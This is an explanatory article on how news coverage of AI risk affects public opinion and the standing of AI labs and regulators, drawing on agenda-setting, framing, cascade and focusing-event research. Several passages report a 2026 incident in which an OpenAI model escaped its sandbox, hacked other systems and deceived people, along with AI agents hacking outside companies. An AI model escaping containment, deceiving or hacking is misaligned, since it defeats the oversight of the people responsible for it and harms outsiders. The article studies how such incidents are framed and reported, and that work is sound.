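# How media coverage shapes public opinion on AI risk and the legitimacy of AI labs and regulators

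## How news can change opinions, trust and legitimacy

Media coverage of AI risk consists of news reports and commentary about the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) causes or might cause, the people who warn of them, and the companies and governments responsible. These harms range from lost jobs and privacy breaches to extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans. Political scientists and communication researchers study whether this coverage changes public opinion and whether it strengthens or weakens the standing of AI labs and regulators. AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Regulators are the public bodies that make, apply or advise on rules for AI, including government testing institutes.

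In a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online, an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox" (the closed computing environment meant to contain it), hacked others and engaged in deception. In *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), Engagious recommends that campaigners use the incident as the middle step of an argument for safety guardrails, between present harms such as lost jobs and future catastrophes.

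A reader who has given AI little thought may come away from that story believing that AI models can escape human control. The subject may become more salient, meaning that it matters more to the reader relative to other issues, such as prices or health care. The reader may form a policy preference, perhaps for compulsory testing before a lab releases a model. Their trust in OpenAI, the expectation that the company will act competently and honestly, may fall. They may also start to doubt OpenAI's legitimacy, its right to build such systems at all.

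Any of these can change without the others changing. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from May and June 2026. About 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. Among those who thought extinction was likely, roughly nine in ten ranked two other issues higher.

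### Agenda-setting, framing and elite cues

Agenda-setting is the influence of news on which issues people think are important, rather than on what they believe about those issues. In the classic study, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They chose voters who had not firmly settled on a candidate because these voters seemed the most open to campaign news. Interviewers asked them to name the two or three main things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, the researchers collected the nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that supplied almost all of the town's political news. They sorted the items by topic and prominence, counting a television story as major if it ran for at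 least 45 seconds or was among the first three. The correlation between the media's emphasis and the issues voters named was 0.967 for major items and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

Correlations that high are partly a product of the method. McCombs and Shaw compared the town's voters as one group with its media as one group, over a handful of issues, and did not check whether the people who worried about law and order were the ones who had read about it. They wrote that the correlations did not prove agenda-setting, but they argued against two other explanations. One was that voters and journalists were reacting separately to the same events, but few voters could follow the campaign except through the media. The other was that editors were covering what their audiences already cared about, yet earlier research had found that journalists and readers had very different tastes.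 The question was still unsettled in 1982, when *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* described the follow-up studies as a source of "considerable confusion", partly over whether coverage shaped voters' concerns or the reverse.

The argument that voters had no way to learn about events except through the news applies only partly to AI. Someone who uses a chatbot at work, or whose colleague has lost a job to one, has evidence that doesn't come from journalists. But nobody has first-hand experience of extinction risk, so people depend much more on what others report about it.

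Framing means stressing some aspects of an issue over others, which can change how people judge it. One article on the Hugging Face incident might describe a model that "escaped" and "lied", while another might describe a company that failed to secure its own test environment. Both could be accurate, but the first gives readers a reason to fear the technology and the second gives them a reason to blame managers. Different laws would address each concern. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) examines this kind of contrast. Before and after reading a briefing packet, participants answered questions including who is responsible when AI does harm, whether humans are losing control and whether safety testing works.

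An elite cue is a signal from a politician, expert or other prominent figure that people use to form an opinion. The best-known account of how cues work is the political scientist John Zaller's "receive-accept-sample" model, from his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. As the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, summarises it, people who follow politics closely receive more political messages. People resist messages that clash with their leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. The messages they accept form a loose and often contradictory stock of considerations. When a pollster asks their opinion, they average the considerations that come to mind first.

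The model predicts that if the leaders of both US parties called for compulsory testing of new AI models, support would rise most among people who follow politics closely. If one party's leaders then attacked testing for slowing American industry, these people would divide along party lines, while those who pay little attention to politics would hardly react.

Zaller has since narrowed the claim, though *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) still finds strong signs of cue-taking. Among the best-informed quarter of voters in a 2008 survey, 84% of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27% of the rest. The two issues have no logical connection, so party leaders are a plausible source of the pairing, though Zaller acknowledges that a single survey also fits other explanations. He also accepts research by the political scientist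 Gabriel Lenz showing that partisans adopt their leaders' positions but give them little weight when voting: "They parrot the party line, but do not vote it." Zaller also came to think that politicians often tailor their cues to what they expect the public to want. A senator's warning about AI could therefore raise the share of people who tell pollsters they want regulation without changing how anyone votes.

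### Legitimacy, and how it differs from trust

Most researchers on legitimacy start from Suchman's (1995) definition in *Managing Legitimacy*: a general perception that an organisation's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms, values and beliefs of the society around it. Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), including Suchman, prefer to drop "desirable" in their review *Organizational Legitimacy*, because an organisation can be legitimate without being liked. Suchman distinguished three forms of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy depends on whether the organisation serves the interests of the people judging it, moral legitimacy on whether they approve of what it does, and cognitive legitimacy on whether it makes sense to them, to the point where they take it for granted.

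| Form | What people think of an AI lab that has it | What people think of a regulator that has it |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Its chatbot saves me time, so I gain from its existence | Its rules protect me from faulty or dangerous products |
| Moral | Building more capable models is a worthy aim, and the lab goes about it decently | An elected government ought to control dangerous technology, and this body does so fairly |
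| Cognitive | Companies invent things; the question of who allowed it does not come up | Governments inspect food and medicines, and AI is one more product |

News can probably affect cognitive legitimacy the most. According to Deephouse and colleagues, most judgments of legitimacy are passive, meaning that people accept the organisations around them without examining them until some event prompts them to. A widely reported incident can be that event, and it can move a lab from being "accepted" to being "debated" even if most readers end up siding with the lab. AI regulators start from a weaker position than food inspectors because people have had little time to get used to a testing institute that is a few years old.

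It also matters what critics attack. The complaint that OpenAI failed to contain a model is what Deephouse and colleagues, following earlier authors, call a performance challenge, meaning that the company has done its job badly. Better security would answer that complaint, but not the complaint that no company should build machines that might end humanity, which is a value challenge.

The public can distrust an institution and still think it has the right to act, because trust and legitimacy rest on different judgments. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a September 2023 survey in which 60% of UK respondents said their government was doing too little to regulate AI and 3% said too much. In a May 2023 survey, 68% of UK adults had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. If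 both surveys describe the same public, at least 28% wanted more regulation from a government they did not expect to regulate well, because the two shares add up to 128%. These people probably accepted the government's right to regulate AI, since they wanted it to do more.

The evidence on companies is harder to interpret. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues also report that 82% of US voters in July 2023 agreed that tech executives cannot be trusted to regulate the AI industry themselves, but agreeing with this does not imply that AI labs should close. Boersma notes in *Organizational legitimacy and legitimizing myths* that Volkswagen's sales rebounded after its ethical transgressions and that 2.6 billion people stayed on Facebook after that company's. Customers who stay may regard a company as legitimate, or they may lack a better alternative. Surveys could separate these motives, but Deephouse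 and colleagues note that general-population surveys on the legitimacy of particular organisations are rare. Pollsters mostly ask about trust, and writers then treat the answers as measures of legitimacy.

### What each research design can show

Content analysis is the systematic coding of news texts to measure their topics, tone and sources. If it is done well and coders agree on how to classify each item, researchers can use it to establish whether stories about extinction risk have become more common or whether reporters quote lab executives more often than regulators. They need other evidence to establish whether anyone read the stories or changed their mind.

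*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a correlational survey to examine how trust in government, trust in AI companies and perceived risk relate to support for slowing down AI development and banning certain advanced systems. The analysis controls for sex, income, education, politics and how often people come across AI systems or news about them. The study presents its results as associations. The controls rule out some other explanations for them, but don't establish the direction of influence, since people who already fear AI may seek out alarming stories.

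A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to read different texts and comparing their answers. Any difference too large to be due to chance must then come from the texts. But participants read something they might have skipped at home, with no competing story beside it, and usually answer minutes later. Zaller's model gives a reason to expect inflated effects under those conditions, because it holds that people answer from whatever comes to mind first, and participants have just read the text. Experiments on AI news are therefore better at showing that a text can change opinion than at showing how much ordinary coverage does.

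Polls before and after an event measure opinion under real conditions, in which some people see the news and others miss it. They suit the study of focusing events, the sudden and widely reported events that draw public and official attention to a problem. But other news in the same weeks may also shift opinion, and there is no unexposed group for comparison. With 1,000 respondents in each poll, sampling error alone can produce a shift of about four percentage points. Pollsters must also have asked the same question before the event, which takes luck or a regular survey. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, knew of no long-running tracker of AI attitudes in the United States. A German tracker surveyed about 1,000 people a month between 2020 and 2024.

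Because of these limits, a rise in coverage alongside a rise in worry is weak evidence that the coverage caused the worry. In December 2022, 38% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI; by August 2023 the figure was 52%. In between, news about AI multiplied, AI systems became much more capable, and many more people tried them. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues mention all three changes without attributing the shift to any of them. Editors may also commission more stories because readers are already anxious. Or coverage may feed on itself in an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible whether or not it is true. The surge in reporting after ChatGPT's release also cannot explain an earlier rise in support for AI regulation, which went from 57% to 66% in the United States and from 66% to 80%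 in the United Kingdom between 2020 and October 2022.

### How question wording changes the results

Two surveys of the British public in the second half of 2023 asked almost the same question but found very different levels of concern. In one, from October, 48% said the risks of AI outweigh the benefits and 38% said the opposite. In the other, by the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), 28% saw more risks and 14% saw more benefits. The gap arises largely because 43% told the ONS that the risks and benefits were equal, while only 14% in the October survey gave neither of the two main answers. Dreksler, Law and colleagues use the ONS figures to show how selective reporting misleads. Reporting only the 28% suggests that the public is relaxed, while reporting 28% against 14% suggests that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one. Both versions leave out the largest group, who saw risks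 and benefits as equal.

Polls that ask about feelings can also give different results from polls that ask for judgments. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* compares two US polls from 2025. Ipsos found that 42% of people said the benefits of AI outweigh the costs and 41% said the reverse. Pew found that 50% were concerned and 10% were excited. These results do not contradict each other, because a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still feel uneasy about it, but a headline writer could use them to support opposite stories. Second Raven adds that respondents mean different things by "AI".

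One objection to survey questions about extinction is that asking them plants the fear. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in a survey of AI researchers and argued that asking about AI in those terms promotes the idea of extinction. Half of those who answered the survey put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more.

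In April 2023, YouGov tested whether the context given in a poll changed the general public's answers about AI. Its first poll had asked about AI ending humanity after a question that mentioned profound risks. The second dropped that earlier question and listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction. Concern was almost identical, with 18% very concerned. YouGov also tried three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 58% with no arguments, 61% with an argument in favour and 60% with arguments on both sides.

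So wording does not always matter, and in these few cases the answer options affected the results more than the text before them. The level of concern in any one poll therefore depends partly on its design. When the same question gets different answers over time, as in Pew's rise from 38% to 52%, that is better evidence that opinion changed, whatever the cause.

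## Two criticisms of AI coverage

Critics accuse AI journalism of two opposite faults. Some say it spreads unwarranted fear, which pushes governments into bad rules. Others say it promotes the companies it covers by repeating their promises or, less obviously, their warnings. A few people make both complaints, because a frightening story about a product can also make the product look impressive.

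### The case that coverage spreads unwarranted fear

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, has written about what she calls "AI panic" since 2023. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she begins with what people choose to read. In February 2023, the New York Times published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to break up journalist Kevin Roose's marriage. Microsoft's chief technology officer said it was one of the most-read stories in the paper's history. A Guardian writer reported that an article on worst-case AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. Such figures give editors a reason to commission more alarming coverage, whatever they think of it.

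Alarming coverage then spreads from tabloids to more prestigious publications. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, Weiss-Blatt finds "psycho chatbot" headlines funny in a British tabloid but objects to similar material in prestige newspapers, such as a New York Times essay titled "If we don't master AI, it will master us". Readers who discount tabloids have less reason to discount Time magazine, which put "The End of Humanity" on its cover in June 2023.

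Weiss-Blatt also objects that articles rarely mention the three wealthy donors who, by her account, made possible hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risks from AI. The Future of Life Institute, which lobbies for strict rules, received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021. Many of the best-known warnings come from two overlapping movements. The "rationality" movement is an online community devoted to better reasoning, whose leading figures regard advanced AI as a threat to human existence. Effective altruism tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. Someone who reads warnings from ten organisations may take them for ten independent judgments, although the organisations may share donors, friends and reading lists.

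Quoting both sides does not necessarily help. Fox News commented on an article that contrasted the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who said he had trouble sleeping, with a more hopeful executive from Meta. It predicted that readers would remember Bengio. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, criticizes a documentary for a different reason. She thinks that by giving equal standing to the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on extinction risk, the film makes some claims seem more credible than they are.

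The last step in the argument is that this coverage leads to strict rules. Weiss-Blatt notes that stringent AI bills appeared around the world shortly after the headlines of 2023. She also lists proposals from people who fear extinction, including computer surveillance, the closure of open-source models, criminal liability for developers and exclusive government control of labs. The timing does not show that the headlines produced the bills, since the arrival of ChatGPT gave legislators a separate reason to act. But legislators who believe that everyone may die will consider few rules too burdensome.

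Research on frightening risks supports this part of the case. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) describes an experiment on what people would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in water. When the description was vivid, people would pay no more to remove a risk ten times as large. In another experiment, people demanded the same payment to accept a painful but harmless electric shock whether its probability was 1% or 100%. Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue that governments also neglect probabilities because they answer to public pressure. Readers might therefore react to a 1% chance of extinction much as they would to a 50% chance. Effective altruists would reply that even a 1% chance justifies a great deal of effort, so ignoring the exact figure does less harm here than with arsenic.

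Some officials and investors accuse particular people of spreading fear on purpose. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, wrote that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to a company's advantage, for instance through rules that a rich lab can afford to follow but a startup cannot. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, and a warning about AI spread widely online. Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the backlash against AI was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*).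 Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and grouped them with the Russia investigation and climate change.

Weiss-Blatt's argument about incentives requires much less evidence than these accusations, which assume that somebody organised a campaign. Her argument can be true even if every journalist and safety advocate is sincere.

### How an availability cascade works

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the general process in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), long before the argument over AI. They begin with the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. A striking event supplies the example, and two kinds of social influence then make it more prominent.

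The first is informational. Suppose Ames says a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but believes it because Ames seems to. Cotton would have dismissed the idea, but takes it seriously because both Ames and Barr believe it. Douglas sees three worried people and accepts the claim without further thought, and Entin concludes that so many friends cannot all be wrong. None of them has tested the soil. Each is behaving sensibly, since people with little information of their own often do well to learn from others, but the group ends up firmly believing something on almost no evidence.

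The other influence is reputation, since a person may repeat a claim in public without believing it to avoid looking callous or foolish. An official who considers a chemical spill harmless may still express concern about it in speeches. Listeners can't easily tell whether the concern is sincere, so the speeches persuade some of them. As fewer people voice doubts, some of the remaining doubters change their minds and others keep quiet. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists, companies and officials who try to start this process, many of whom believe what they say.

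Their longest example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built beside an old canal that held more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. The canal overflowed in 1976, and local newspapers began to report residents' fears. Tests found carcinogens in basements, at low levels that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not consider threatening. Lois Gibbs, a resident alarmed by the newspaper stories, went from door to door and became a national figure. The state's governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families. In 1980 someone leaked a study that had found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents, and the New York Times put it on the front page before the EPA's reviewers had checked it. By the time scientists discredited the study, President Carter had ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress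 passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites.

According to Kuran and Sunstein, nobody ever proved that Love Canal posed a significant risk to anyone. The Superfund law outlasted the evidence that had helped to pass it, and by 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to the programme. Critics of AI panic fear that AI coverage will likewise lead to expensive rules that remain after the scare behind them has collapsed.

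However, a claim can spread this way and still be true. Ames could have been right about the dump, and Entin would have come to believe it in the same way. Kuran and Sunstein write that campaigns of this kind often do good by overcoming public apathy, and they include the struggle for black civil rights among their examples of cascades. They also warn of the reverse, in which people stop mentioning a serious danger because nobody around them mentions it. Calling the fear of extinction a cascade therefore offers an explanation of how people came to hold it, but does not show that they are wrong.

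Parts of the theory fit AI well. People rely most on each other when they can't check a claim themselves, and almost no reader can check a claim about extinction. The reputational part fits less well, at least in the United States, because social pressure runs in both directions. Someone who voices fear of AI may win approval from friends in San Francisco and ridicule from Trump's supporters. Kuran and Sunstein allow for "local" cascades that spread through one group but not another, so the belief that AI risk is a hoax could spread among Trump's supporters the same way the belief in doom spreads elsewhere.

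Repetition alone also seems to have had little effect for years. Fortune (2026) argues that earlier warnings, such as AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's in May 2023, had no public backlash to build on, whereas Coxon's came when many people were already angry about data centres. There was also new evidence by then. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) mentions a series of episodes in which AI agents hacked outside companies. People who became more worried after reading about those episodes were responding at least partly to events.

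### Replies to the charge of fearmongering

Several journalists Weiss-Blatt interviewed defended negative coverage. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said that news exists partly to hold people to account, which congratulating a company does not do. Matthew Hutson of the New Yorker argued that AI differs in kind from social media because it may act on its own. If Hutson is right, journalists should cover AI with more alarm than they covered Facebook, and the difference that troubles Weiss-Blatt is not a sign of panic.

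Columbia Journalism Review offers a more modest defence, arguing that expert disagreement about whether AI threatens human existence is itself a reason for reporters to take the question seriously. Many of the AI researchers who answered the survey that Dietterich declined to join saw a real chance of extinction or something similarly severe. A reporter who left out such views would be hiding them from readers. This defends reporting the dispute, but not headlines that treat one side as settled. Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, found the people in the industry who warn of apocalypse more panicked than before and harder to dismiss.

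Weiss-Blatt's request that reporters name the funders of AI warnings is reasonable, because knowing who pays for a warning helps readers decide how closely to check it. But funding does not make a warning false, so the point about donors is weaker evidence against the warnings than it may seem.

Anthropic's defenders rejected Sacks's account of the company's motives. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman sided with Anthropic, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rebutted the accusation, as Nolan reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025). Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose essay had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration on many issues, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In the passages of the essay that 404 Media quotes,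 Clark describes AI as "a real and mysterious creature" but also urges people to master their fears so that they can learn to live with it, so the essay is not simply scaremongering.

Weiss-Blatt's own newsletter raises another difficulty. Reletter's *AI PANIC*, a directory entry for the newsletter, includes a post in which she reports a study on which AI harms would move people to act and concludes that years of talk about human extinction "failed to resonate with the public". Jain's poll fits that conclusion, since most of the voters who thought extinction likely still ranked other issues higher. If the public has stayed calm, any panic must be among editors, donors and legislators. It could still lead to rules, but not because frightened voters demanded them.

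### The case that coverage promotes the industry

Researchers who have analysed the tone of AI news have mostly found it too friendly. In his 2024 review of their work, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen concluded that coverage was generally positive, that industry sources tended to lead it and that reporters often took claims about the technology at face value. Nielsen directed the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, which had carried out some of the research.

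Reporters can produce such coverage without admiring the industry. A product launch gives a newsroom a subject, a date and somebody to interview. In a 2018 study of the British press, nearly 60% of articles followed industry products, initiatives or announcements, and the researchers thought this coverage created an expectation that AI could solve nearly any problem. Canadian researchers found that outlets in their country treated AI more as business news than as science. A business reporter will naturally ask who stands to gain from a new system, but may leave it to others to check whether it works as described.

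Nielsen also quotes Timnit Gebru, the founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, who complained that the same news organisations "hype stuff up during 'AI summers'" without looking in their archives. AI summers are the periods of high hopes and generous funding that have recurred since the field began, and the archives show how confident predictions from earlier summers turned out. Nielsen judges her largely right. But a claim that a reporter failed to check may still be true. AI models have become far more capable since Nielsen's review, so past disappointments are a weaker guide than they were.

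A related criticism applies to bad news about AI. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype". The writer Cory Doctorow explains it in Pluralistic's *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype* as criticism that repeats its target's self-serving myths. His example is a speech in which Barack Obama blamed "the algorithm" for conspiratorial thinking. Doctorow objects that this treats technology companies as evil geniuses when they are not geniuses. An advertiser who hears that a company's algorithm can control minds might well want to advertise with that company.

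The same reasoning applies to extinction. Vice made the connection in its introduction to an interview with Vinsel, writing that people say a technology could ruin everyone "when they're selling something". A model that could end humanity must be extraordinarily powerful, and a customer might hope to use some of that power to write software or run a warehouse. Investors may draw a similar conclusion. *Hype, financial narratives, and self-fulfilling prophecies in surveillance capitalism* (Törnberg, 2025) studies the effect on investors in the case of internet platforms, whose critics condemn them for having unprecedented powers to extract monopoly profits. An investor could read that criticism as a reason to buy shares.

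A warning can also distinguish one lab from its rivals. In Crilly's *Security expert* (2026), a security expert dismisses Anthropic's dire warnings about its own AI as "pure hype", and Crilly says the company presents itself as the responsible lab, the only one people can really trust. On this view, a news story that repeats the warnings without examining them gives the company free publicity for both the strength of its product and its good character.

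Talk of extinction may also draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which Vinsel makes a similar complaint about academics who denounce technology's harms in public but choose to study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet. New Lines Magazine gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016, which became extremely racist without becoming conscious or trying to overthrow anyone. A newsroom that watches for conscious or rebellious AI may be slow to notice failures like Tay's. Weiss-Blatt (2023) likewise lists "distracting people from the real issues" among the methods of what she calls panic as a business.

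### Replies to the charge of promotion

Many of the people who sell AI don't welcome public fear of it, though they should if fear sells AI to the public. Curi and Caputo report that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that labs use, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft are trying to promote a more positive message to win over ordinary people amid a populist backlash. Trump, who thinks the danger is a hoax, has asked why chief executives would seek regulations that could cripple their own companies. Sacks answers that such rules would hurt smaller rivals more. That could be true of some rules, such as those requiring expensive testing. But in September 2026 several leaders of AI labs called for a general slowdown, which would hold back the largest labs too.

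Critics can respond that fear may repel the public and still attract investors. The reports from Washington are some evidence against this. Curi and Caputo describe a memo by a Trump political adviser that cast Amodei as a founder of effective altruism and blamed the movement for building an "AI-doom pipeline". They call the attacks worrying for investors, since Anthropic was preparing to go public. A month later, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI leaders were becoming a serious political liability.

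Safety advocates argue that losses like these show the warnings are sincere, because people who only wanted to sell a product would avoid a message that lost them money or standing. The argument is inconclusive for a company. Anthropic may not have foreseen the attacks, and customers who want a careful supplier may have made up for what it lost in Washington. The argument is stronger for individuals. Coxon resigned from a job, and Bengio, an academic, was not advertising a lab's product when he described his sleepless nights. Weiss-Blatt could answer that alarm also brings advocates money and attention through donors, and some of them have surely benefited. But the advocates' motives don't show whether the danger is real.

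Not every journalist agrees that present and future harms compete for attention. Karen Hao, then at the Wall Street Journal, told Weiss-Blatt that the long-term worries grow out of real short-term ones, which will get worse if nobody deals with them. A reporter who shares that view could use a story about losing control of AI to explain a chatbot's current failures, though readers may not make the connection.

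### Where the two criticisms conflict

Weiss-Blatt cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13% were about helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI, while Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies that mostly found positive coverage. Both findings can be right, because headlines are often more dramatic than the articles beneath them, and most of the studies behind Nielsen's conclusion came before the boom in coverage of chatbots. Nielsen accepts that early work on headlines about generative AI is more in line with Weiss-Blatt's concerns. The two therefore disagree mainly about coverage since 2023, and about whether the alarming items that people remember are typical of it.

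The two sides also disagree about whose views fill the news. If Weiss-Blatt is right, safety advocates with shared funders should have a large and largely unexplained presence, while companies should dominate if Nielsen is right. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers have to record what each person said as well as who employs them. Amodei, for example, runs a lab and is also among the most prominent people warning about AI, so sorting sources only by employer would put his warnings in the same "industry" category as a Microsoft sales pitch.

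Weiss-Blatt agrees with the critics of hype that extinction stories crowd out other harms, but Sacks's complaint suggests otherwise. He blamed Anthropic's fearmongering for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups, which implies that alarm creates demand for AI rules in general. If so, a frightening story about extinction might also help people who want laws against biased hiring software. But if attention is limited, the same story would hurt their cause and spare companies some awkward questions about products already on sale. Experiments can test this by giving some participants an extinction story and then asking everyone how much they worry about bias, lost jobs and false information.

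## Two views of how much a news event can change

Both criticisms of AI coverage assume that it has effects worth worrying about. People who study politics disagree about how large those effects can be, even when the news is dramatic. Some think a single event can make it possible to pass laws that looked hopeless a month earlier. Others think attention soon moves elsewhere, and slower influences such as jobs and electricity prices determine what people think of AI.

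### Focusing events and policy windows

Safety advocates often speak of "warning shots", incidents that alert people to a larger danger without being catastrophic themselves. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such an incident would matter politically as well as scientifically. Pauses and mandatory oversight currently look infeasible, but a concrete failure could make a fear that had seemed abstract look reasonable.

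The political scientist John Kingdon explained how this might work in a 1984 book on policymaking in Washington. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes the three "streams" in his account, which run separately most of the time. The first is problems. Officials can attend to only a fraction of them, and an accident or scandal may push one to the top of their agenda. The second is proposals, which specialists revise for years until they seem workable, affordable and acceptable to colleagues. The third is politics, including elections and changes in the national mood, which determine whether officials want to act.

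A law becomes likely when all three come together in a short "window of opportunity". Attention moves too fast for anyone to design a solution from scratch, so successful advocates have one ready and wait for a problem to attach it to. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew a complaint that fits this account. Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, objected that Coxon's warning reached a vast audience but did not tell people what to do about it.

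A news event that gets officials' attention may still not change policy. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews later research that divides Kingdon's policy window in two. In the first window, advocates use the event to get a proposal or a commitment from officials. In the second, politicians have to build a coalition to pass the policy, and opponents with enough votes or a veto can still defeat it.

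Kingdon called the events that open windows "focusing events", but he used the term loosely for disasters, symbols that catch on and policymakers' personal experiences. The political scientist Thomas Birkland narrowed it to rare events that do harm or suggest future harm, affect a specific place or community, and become known to officials and the public at the same time, a definition he restates in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019). In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated debate in their policy area. Interest groups then often fought to widen the argument or to contain it.

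The OpenAI model's escape from its sandbox fits this definition better than Coxon's resignation does. Nobody planned the escape, and it harmed outsiders. Birkland excludes events that the main participants can plan to their advantage, such as rallies, and someone who resigns in protest chooses when to do it. He also concedes that researchers can tell how much an event mattered only by watching what follows, which he does for two years.

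### What had changed before Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost coolant, and part of its fuel melted. Regulators then tightened the rules on operator training and emergency planning. By the early 1980s utilities were planning far fewer new plants, and many people still believe the accident caused the industry's collapse.

Birkland draws on work by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones to show how much had changed before the accident. For years the Atomic Energy Commission, whose mandate was to promote civilian nuclear power, and a single congressional committee had dominated policy. The public heard that nuclear energy was cheap, abundant and safe. By the mid-1970s people had come to see it as risky, several committees influenced policy, and a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission focused on regulating the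 industry. Baumgartner and Jones judged that by 1974, five years before the accident, the civilian nuclear option was "for all practical purposes, dead".

The accident may still have mattered, for example by making a revival harder. But it can't have started a decline that was already under way, and people who remember only the accident will overestimate how much one event can change.

Not everyone drew the same lesson from the Three Mile Island accident. It killed no one and did no visible damage, so the nuclear industry presented it as a success for "defence in depth", the practice of building several layers of protection. Industry representatives were much more willing to discuss it before Congress than oil companies were to discuss the 1989 Exxon Valdez tanker spill, which had produced pictures of oil-covered birds in the Alaskan wilderness.

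AI labs could respond to an incident in the same way as the nuclear industry. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, points out that nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so sceptics can always call it a minor bug that engineers have since fixed. It criticises people who promise to take a risk seriously after a warning shot, because they will count an event as a warning shot only if it persuades them.

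When an event does lead to laws, they may have little to do with its cause. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, before any official inquiry into how they had happened. According to Birkland, the political right had wanted many of its provisions for years. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, politicians and journalists blamed guns, video games and lax parenting, among other things. The laws Congress passed dealt mainly with criminal penalties and school security funding, which were easy to legislate on.

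*Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* applies this reasoning to a future AI catastrophe. It suggests that a disaster caused by people misusing AI might empower those who mostly fear an AI takeover, and that these people might then govern badly. On this view, a single event can change a great deal, but nobody can be confident about the direction of the change.

### The Overton window

Joseph Overton, an analyst at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, developed a simpler picture of political change in the 1990s. His colleague Lehman (2009) explains that Overton arranged the possible policies on a subject from least to most government intervention. At any time, only a group of neighbouring policies on this scale, called the Overton window, is politically acceptable. A politician who supports a policy outside the window risks a hard fight for re-election. For AI, the scale might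 run from no special rules, through compulsory testing, to a ban on more capable models.

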